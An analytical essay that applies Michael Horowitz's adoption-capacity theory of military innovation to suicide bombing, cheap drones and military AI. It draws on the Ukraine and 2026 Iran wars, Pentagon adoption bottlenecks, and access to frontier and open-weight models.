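Suicide bombing is cheap but disrupts the organizations that adopt it, the reverse of the nuclear case. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz explains that groups had to change whom they recruited and how they trained them, and that experience in other kinds of attack could get in the way. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA were all well established before the tactic spread in the early 1980s, and all were slow to adopt it or never did. Al-Qaeda had little operational history to unlearn, and in the 1990s it had money, weapons and committed members. It still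 sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before bombing two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, which suggests that some of the necessary knowledge could only come from people who already had it.

### The dispute over age and size

Horowitz also tested the theory statistically on 233 terrorist groups and found that younger ones were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. Andrea and Mauro Gilli challenged this result in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), arguing that groups adopted the tactic because they faced technologically superior enemies, and that Horowitz had measured the groups' flexibility badly.

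Horowitz measured a group's age from its founding to 2006, whether or not the group still existed. As the Gillis explain in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, a group that formed in 1983 and one that formed in 2005 would have ages of 23 and 1, even if each had lasted only a year. So the variable mostly records when a group began. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and those attacks may have inspired people who wanted to use the tactic from the start. The Gillis proposed size as a better measure. Clayton Christensen, whose language of disruptive innovation Horowitz uses, wrote about the difficulties of large firms and gave examples of old firms that adapted and young ones that didn't.

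Horowitz replied in January 2015 that the Gillis had misunderstood the theory. He said it drew on a wider body of management research, especially Rebecca Henderson's study of firms that made chip-printing equipment, and gave no reason to expect size to matter. Its core prediction was that groups founded before 1981, when the innovation first appeared, would adopt it less often than groups founded later. The Gillis answered that Henderson also treats size as an obstacle. They also found a footnote in Horowitz's own article suggesting that size might reduce adoption, though he lacked the data to test this.

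I find it hard to see how the founding date could settle the matter.

Groups that formed later had also seen more suicide attacks they could copy, so they may have adopted the tactic because they were more flexible or because they had more examples. Some groups that never adopted it may have been able to but not wanted to. When the Gillis added the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army as a measure of incentive, Horowitz's key variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack static targets such as police stations, not tanks. The Gillis conceded that the measure was imperfect, so their explanation is also uncertain.

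The dispute weakens the statistical test more than the general idea that organisation matters. The Gillis themselves have argued elsewhere that organisation limits the spread of drone warfare. The choice of measure makes little difference for the American armed forces, because they are both large and old.

### AI as an enabling technology

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz calls AI an enabler, like electricity or the combustion engine. Unlike a missile, which has one basic purpose, AI can steer a vehicle, sort drone footage or help a commander run a battle. He says that no armed force had yet used it in a way that counted as a military innovation. Military AI had not reached the stage of the tank's first use in the First World War, let alone the German combination of tanks, radios and aircraft in 1940.

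Horowitz's theory needed adapting for AI because he had designed it for innovations whose costs and demands were visible. In 2018 nobody could say what the AI equivalent of a carrier group would look like, but he could still ask how AI might change fighting, which organisations would resist it and how fast it would spread.

Resistance to military AI depends on how it is used. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video with image recognition, helps people do an existing job and threatens no senior officer's career. Replacing a few expensive fighters with swarms of cheap drones would threaten the standing of pilots, who dominate the US Air Force. Horowitz cites as a warning the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself. The Navy decided against an armed successor and bought a refuelling drone to support its crewed aircraft, which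 looks rather like the Royal Navy's use of carriers to support battleships.

Cost is also harder to judge than it is for a ship. A Reaper flown by an algorithm would look the same as one flown by a remote pilot, because only the software differs. Training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of computing hardware, but running it takes far less, and software is easy to copy. The first developer may therefore face a much higher barrier than someone who steals or buys the algorithm.

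### Two scenarios for military AI

Horowitz's first scenario assumes that the important military uses stay close to commercial ones. Companies then spread the technology, rivals copy it for profit, and countries such as Singapore or Brazil can become leaders or fast followers. First-mover advantages don't last long. With quality roughly equal, armed forces may compete on numbers again, and on how well they organise. In 1940, Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had worked out a better way to use them together.

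In the second scenario, the most valuable uses have no close civilian counterpart. An algorithm that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed might need secret research, and even ordinary image recognition would need protection from enemies who try to hack or deceive it. Expensive computing could exclude most countries. Leading countries would keep their advantage for longer, and competition would centre on powers such as the United States, China and Russia. But a leader that failed to reorganise would lose more, because a rival that moved ahead would be hard to catch.

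Commercial technology can be expensive, which makes the division less clear. A company may spend heavily on computing to train a model and then sell access to it worldwide. Other countries can use that model without being able to build one, but they depend on the seller if a war starts. The two components of financial intensity, unit cost and civilian use, can therefore have opposite effects on how AI spreads.

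By 2020 Horowitz treated the scenarios more as two coexisting kinds of use than as alternative futures. He expected most military AI to come from commercial algorithms and to give only limited first-mover advantages. Specialised uses, such as managing a complex battle, would be rarer but could give much larger advantages. He also thought just seeing a rival's algorithm work could help others copy it, and that falling computing costs would help them further.

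Both articles concern narrow AI, systems for one kind of task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In 2018 Horowitz doubted that any country could get far enough ahead in general AI to lock in its lead before others caught up. Two years later he wrote that general AI would give its first developer a substantial advantage. This is the largest change in his view, and it limits how far his forecasts apply now that the leading commercial models handle many kinds of task.

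Horowitz's 2026 work shifts from how fast military AI spreads to how people use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear risk may change as users gain experience. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review interview about the article, Horowitz said that every military system could contain AI within a decade, though often not the most advanced kind. He doubted that a chatbot trained on the internet would help detect a Russian missile launch faster, since detection needs its own data. This fits his 2020 distinction between general and specialised uses.

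He also described an experiment with Lauren Kahn on automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it more accurately. An armed force that has just bought AI may therefore go through a dangerous period of misusing it. Horowitz said the Pentagon had been slow to scale up uses that work, and he didn't conclude that the United States should wait. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight bottlenecks that hinder the Pentagon.

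### Whether commercial technology makes reorganising easier

Work and Brimley, who cite Horowitz's book twice in *20YY*, warned that organisational change may create "substantial adoption barriers" but also expected commercial development to make it easier. Both can be true, because the change can become easier and still be hard, and because commercial technology may lower one organisational barrier but not another. Horowitz expects junior officers who used AI at school to understand its faults better than their seniors do, which should make training easier. But familiarity with AI doesn't determine whether drone operators get promoted over fighter pilots, or whether a navy gives up ships to pay for swarms.

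The book supports Work and Brimley more on financial requirements than on organisational ones. In Horowitz's theory, civilian use lowers financial intensity, while organisational demands depend on how much a force has to change. In his 2018 article, he says those demands will probably be significant whether military AI comes from companies or from secret research. According to a summary of his 2020 talk to the US Defense Department's Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA) programme, the main obstacles to adopting military innovations are often organisational.

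If he is right, robotic weapons belong with suicide bombing among the innovations that cost little but require major organizational change, not in the empty cell where both demands are low. Cheap weapons would still spread quickly, as Work and Brimley predicted. But flexible newcomers would learn to fight with them sooner than many established forces, and the United States would have to worry about losing its lead, not only about seeing it shrink.

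### The electricity comparison

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe draw a different lesson from comparing AI with electricity. In *Engines of Power* (2023), they argue that theories of military innovation focus too much on narrow developments such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. General-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly but after a long delay, and much of the effect comes indirectly through higher productivity in the wider economy. Countries with a strong industrial base in the technology gain the most.

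Horowitz expects general-purpose technologies to spread relatively quickly and to shorten the leader's advantage. Ding and Dafoe's account implies a more lasting advantage for a large industrial power. The two accounts partly concern different things. A working algorithm can reach another country in a day, but the engineers, suppliers and power stations needed to use it throughout that country take decades to build up.

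Horowitz's own example of the railway fits both accounts, because industry made a new way of fighting possible and organisation determined which army used it first. Companies built dense civilian rail networks to carry goods, and European armies could draw on them. By the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces rapidly. Other armies then reorganised to do the same.

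For AI, the disagreement matters most for the United States and China. According to adoption-capacity theory, a leading military can waste its advantage by protecting old roles, as Britain did with the aircraft carrier. Ding and Dafoe's theory suggests that a country with a deep AI industry can recover from a slow start, because the largest military effects arrive late. If that is right, an early lead in fielding AI weapons is weak evidence of who will fight best with them twenty years later.

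## What the spread of drones and military AI shows so far

Horowitz had little combat evidence when he applied his theory to AI in 2018 and 2020. Two wars have since provided much more. Russia and Ukraine now use millions of drones. The United States and Israel fought Iran from 28 February to 8 April 2026. RUSI's *Clear Warning* calls that conflict the first major war between states in which both sides used loitering munitions, drones that can wait over an area before diving on a target.

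The evidence covers three different technologies that commentary tends to conflate: cheap guided drones, software that lets a drone act without its pilot, and AI that helps a headquarters find and rank targets. Most drones in Ukraine still depend on a human pilot, and in Iran the targeting AI helped direct ordinary warplanes.

### Cheap guided drones

In *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn use the term "precise mass" for the use of large numbers of cheap, accurately guided and increasingly autonomous systems. Armed forces used to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. Buyers can now get accurate weapons in large numbers, much as Work and Brimley expected when they predicted the return of mass.

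Ukraine began the war in 2022 with a few hundred unmanned aircraft, according to Eliot Cohen's introduction to Jones and Daniels's *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025). The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that Ukraine makes four million drones a year. The US Army is buying 50,000, which Ukrainian factories would make in under five days at that rate. The Cipher Brief reports that more than 160 manufacturers in Ukraine have pledged 8 million first-person-view (FPV) drones for 2026. These are small craft that a pilot steers through a camera feed. It also attributes over 80% of Russian battlefield casualties to drones. Some of that share may reflect a lack of shells, since in 2022 American factories made only slightly more 155 mm rounds in a month than Ukraine fired in a day.

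Iran launched over 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles in the 2026 war. Missiles caused the costliest American losses that Scharre lists: a $300 million E-3 radar aircraft and damage to five refuelling tankers. The drones did much of their harm by using up the defences. By American estimates, the campaign damaged or destroyed up to 85% of Iran's drone arsenal and the industry behind it. Yet the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)* concludes that Iran could keep imposing costs even when few drones got through. The United States fired roughly half of its Patriot interceptors and 50 to 80% of its longer-range THAAD interceptors.

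A Patriot interceptor costs $4 million, while Iran's long-range Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates. A defender who fires one Patriot at each Shahed therefore spends between 114 and 571 times as much as the attacker. A defender who instead uses a $15,000 Merops interceptor drone spends between 0.4 and 2.1 times as much. The defender's cost disadvantage thus depends heavily on which interceptors it has in stock, and it can change that stock given time.

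Armed groups that have no state, or control only part of one, also have these weapons. In October 2026 Matthew Petti reported in Reason that Hezbollah had surprised the Israeli army with cheap attack drones guided through fibre-optic cables, and that militias on both sides of Yemen's civil war were using similar ones.

### The leader copies a follower

American engineers reverse-engineered the Shahed in 2024 to make practice targets for air defence crews, according to the Oman Observer's *The cheap drones shaping the war with Iran*. Someone then proposed copying it as a weapon, which led to LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. US forces were using the drone against Iran less than a year later.

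LUCAS, a clone of the Shahed-136, marks a reversal for a country that once led the world in guided weapons. It also shows that a large, old military can adopt something fast when little else has to change. LUCAS flies one way to its target, much like a cruise missile, and doesn't replace pilots. The praise for it should be discounted somewhat, because it comes from people involved in the program or the war. The War Zone's *How America's Shahed-136 Clone Became An Indispensable Weapon Of War* recounts that Horowitz was one of the Pentagon officials who pushed for such a drone. The admiral who called it "indispensable" was running the war. Steckler says it remains unclear whether SpektreWorks can mass-produce it.

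### The case against a drone revolution

Andrea and Mauro Gilli expected drones to spread slowly. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft. They argued that building effective drones takes laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country can't easily borrow from other industries, and that using them takes organisational and infrastructural support.

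The industrial half of the argument now looks weak for loitering munitions. Russia has built tens of thousands of drones to Iranian designs, the Houthis make their own versions, and a tiny American firm built a copy. But drone makers still need parts. Chinese drones make up over 80% of the global commercial market, and Ukraine still depends on Chinese components. A force can do without the industrial base the Gillis paper describes if it can buy from a country that has one, but it will need its own if that country stops selling.

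The organisational half has held up better. Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Ukraine's high command at first resisted FPV drones as too crude, but gave in because front-line units needed them and Ukraine risked losing more ground.

Other sceptics accept that drones are everywhere but doubt that they decide wars. *The Drone and AI Delusion*, by the pseudonymous blogger Secretary of Defense Rock (2025), argues that armed forces win through institutions, training, logistics and doctrine, and that enthusiasts mistake a tactical novelty for a strategic one. The Iran war partly supports both views. Iran's drones did not stop the United States from carrying out over 13,000 strikes. But in June the regime was still in place and still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz, so a weaker state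 had used cheap weapons to deny a stronger one its aims, though that is much less than winning.

### Autonomy on board the drone

On-board autonomy is currently used mostly to get around jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone or blocks satellite navigation. Many crews in Ukraine use a simpler method and fly their drones on a long fibre-optic cable. The software alternative is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target and the drone continues to it alone if the link fails. Scharre says many Ukrainian drones can do this over the last several hundred metres. Some long-range drones can fly up to 600 miles without GPS by matching camera images to stored satellite pictures.

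Steckler cites an estimate from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that AI guidance raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. One Ukrainian firm sells a guidance module for $300. If a drone costs c, the module costs m, and the chance of arrival rises from p₁ to p₂, the average cost of one arrival changes from c/p₁ to (c + m)/p₂. For a $1,000 drone and the midpoints of those ranges, that is a fall from about $6,700 to about $1,700. The module pays for itself whenever

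c > m·p₁/(p₂ − p₁)

which here means any drone that costs more than $75. Reaching the target isn't the same as destroying it, and Steckler adds that the precision of these strikes remains low. Still, a cheap add-on has again greatly reduced the number of weapons a crew must use, as guidance kits did for artillery shells.

Software that selects its own target is much rarer. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Russian drone with a commercial Nvidia processor selected its own target on 6 July, killing three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports that a Swedish drone also picked and hit a target by itself in September, though it relied on a map that people had drawn for it. Both cases show that a drone can attack without a pilot choosing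 the target, which is easier than reliably telling soldiers from civilians. In January, the head of the firm that makes the $300 module called the state of drone swarming "overstated".

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, might give drones better judgement. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* explains that the most capable models need more computing power than a small drone can carry, so the drone has to reach them over a link that the enemy can jam. A smaller model can run on the drone, but it can do less. GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two.

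It forecasts that systems as capable as today's frontier models are at least one to three years from fitting on most drones, if hardware limits and efficiency trends hold. Counting from 2026, that means between 2027 and 2029 at the earliest. The forecast covers only whether the model fits. It would also have to think fast enough and fly well, and the models in data centres will have moved on by then. (Steckler works at GovAI, so his similar view of these limits isn't independent support.)

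Until then, the most advanced on-board autonomy will go to small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, such as the unmanned wingmen the US Air Force is testing, while militias and poorer armies will get the $300 module. Horowitz's two scenarios, one built on commercial technology and the other on specialised military systems, may therefore both come true within drone warfare.

### AI for intelligence and command

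The most advanced AI models that militaries already use are in headquarters. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, pools intelligence so that analysts can find and rank targets. According to an official quoted by Steckler, its pace rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with image recognition, and to 5,000 after the addition of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic.

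The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. At the higher rate, Maven could have processed all of them in under three days, so finding targets probably no longer limited the campaign. Aircraft, munitions and people's decisions about what was worth hitting mattered more, and faster processing did nothing to ensure that the strikes served a workable strategy. The military is investigating an airstrike on a school in Minab that killed over 175 children and teachers. Steckler does not attribute the strike to AI, but it shows what is at stake when targets are checked at this speed.

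Scharre expects China's military to have models with the same capabilities within months, and every other armed force and armed group to gain access to such tools. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) partly supports this, reporting tests in which models did some military and intelligence tasks that previously only scarce, highly trained experts could do. But Maven relies on data from satellites, aircraft and intercepts. A group that downloads an equivalent model doesn't get the sensors, and the battle networks that supply such data have spread slowly since 1991.

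### Eight bottlenecks in the US military

Having AI tools has not made the Pentagon good at using them. It created over 100,000 AI agents in the first five months of 2026, but ARI, an advocacy group, says institutional barriers kept the Pentagon from hiring people who understand AI. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis, one American warship captain didn't trust an AI software update in combat and so put off installing it.

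Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, groups such problems into eight bottlenecks, with autonomous drones as his main case. They can be sorted by the two demands in Horowitz's theory:

| Bottleneck | Example | Type of demand | Does the theory predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the chips that capable models need | Neither | No |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators used drones as helpers for helicopters | Organisational | Yes |
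| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the purchase of one drone | Organisational | Yes |
| Political obstacles | Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Mostly neither | Mostly no |
| Industrial challenges | American drones cost far more without Chinese parts | Financial | In part |
| Testing and evaluation | A Navy helicopter drone needed six years from first flight to clearance | Mostly organisational | In part |
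| Integration | Units received drones without doctrine for using them | Organisational | Yes |
| Oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Organisational | In part |

Five of the eight are wholly or mostly organisational, which supports Horowitz's theory over Work and Brimley's hope that commercial technology would make reorganising easier. But Steckler built his framework partly on Horowitz's theory and would naturally look for organisational trouble, so the count is weaker evidence than his cases.

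The best of them is the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. In 2006, a task force in Iraq had shown that teaming drones with Apaches could raise mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. When the Army built regular units around the pairing from 2014, it treated the Shadow as an extra pair of eyes for the helicopter pilot. The drone was slow to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that Apaches could handle, and some units deployed without it. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025. In 2016, a general who ran the Army's aviation centre had explained its reluctance to buy more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." The Royal Navy had treated its early carriers similarly.

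Replicator, a 2023 programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, had delivered only hundreds by August 2025, mostly a loitering munition costing about $100,000 each. It failed for several reasons, including that committees of the existing services chose the aircraft and that no new doctrine came with them.

The industrial bottleneck is harder to explain with Horowitz's theory. He says civilian use makes an innovation cheaper, but for drones this holds only if the buyer will accept Chinese parts. The United States restricts those parts in its weapons, and one manufacturer told CNN that building drones in America is "literally 100 times more expensive". Commercial technology therefore lowers costs for most countries, but not for rivals of the country that dominates the industry.

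Testing and oversight differ from the other steps because some of the delay is deliberate. Steckler wants to keep much of it, since soldiers won't use weapons they can't trust. War can shorten even these steps. Ukraine cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Steckler thinks a major war would also remove most political and bureaucratic obstacles in the United States, but would not quickly fix its shortage of domestically produced rare earth minerals, batteries and older types of chip.

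### Access to the best models

The Pentagon based its third offset strategy on the assumption that AI and robotics could restore an American lead. Scharre argues that no such strategy can work now, because the United States has no discernible advantage in either drones or AI and will not be able to gain one. This is hard to dispute for cheap drones, but his claim about AI goes further than his own evidence, since he also urges Washington to protect its advantage in computing power.

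AI is spreading faster mainly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best ones are Chinese. Scharre cites an estimate that the strongest open-weight models were only three months behind the leading models in October 2025. Chinese firms narrow the gap partly through distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. Open-weight models suit drones especially well because developers can retrain them on military data and run them without a communications link. American companies mostly keep their weights private, so GovAI warns that Chinese models could be better than the American ones US forces can put on drones.

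The need for computing power slows the spread of military AI. The research group Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, but the estimate is consistent with China's shortage of advanced chips. A military with less computing power may have an excellent model but be unable to run it for thousands of analysts at once. The shortage therefore matters more for command systems than for models small enough to run on a drone.

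China may also restrict what it shares. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts technology already public through open-source releases. It could slow the spread of future models, depending on how officials apply it, but it can't recall the ones people have already downloaded.

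Private companies now also control access to military AI. Companies made guided bombs too, but the Pentagon commissioned them and could use them without the makers' consent once they were delivered. Anthropic chooses which countries it sells to, keeps the weights of its models and can change the models after the sale. In 2026 it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

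In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

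The Pentagon can still get frontier AI if one company refuses, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the limits that Anthropic wanted, despite protests from some of their staff. A country with no frontier developer of its own has less bargaining power. It can accept an American company's terms, if the company will sell to it, or download a Chinese model and use it without the developer's support.
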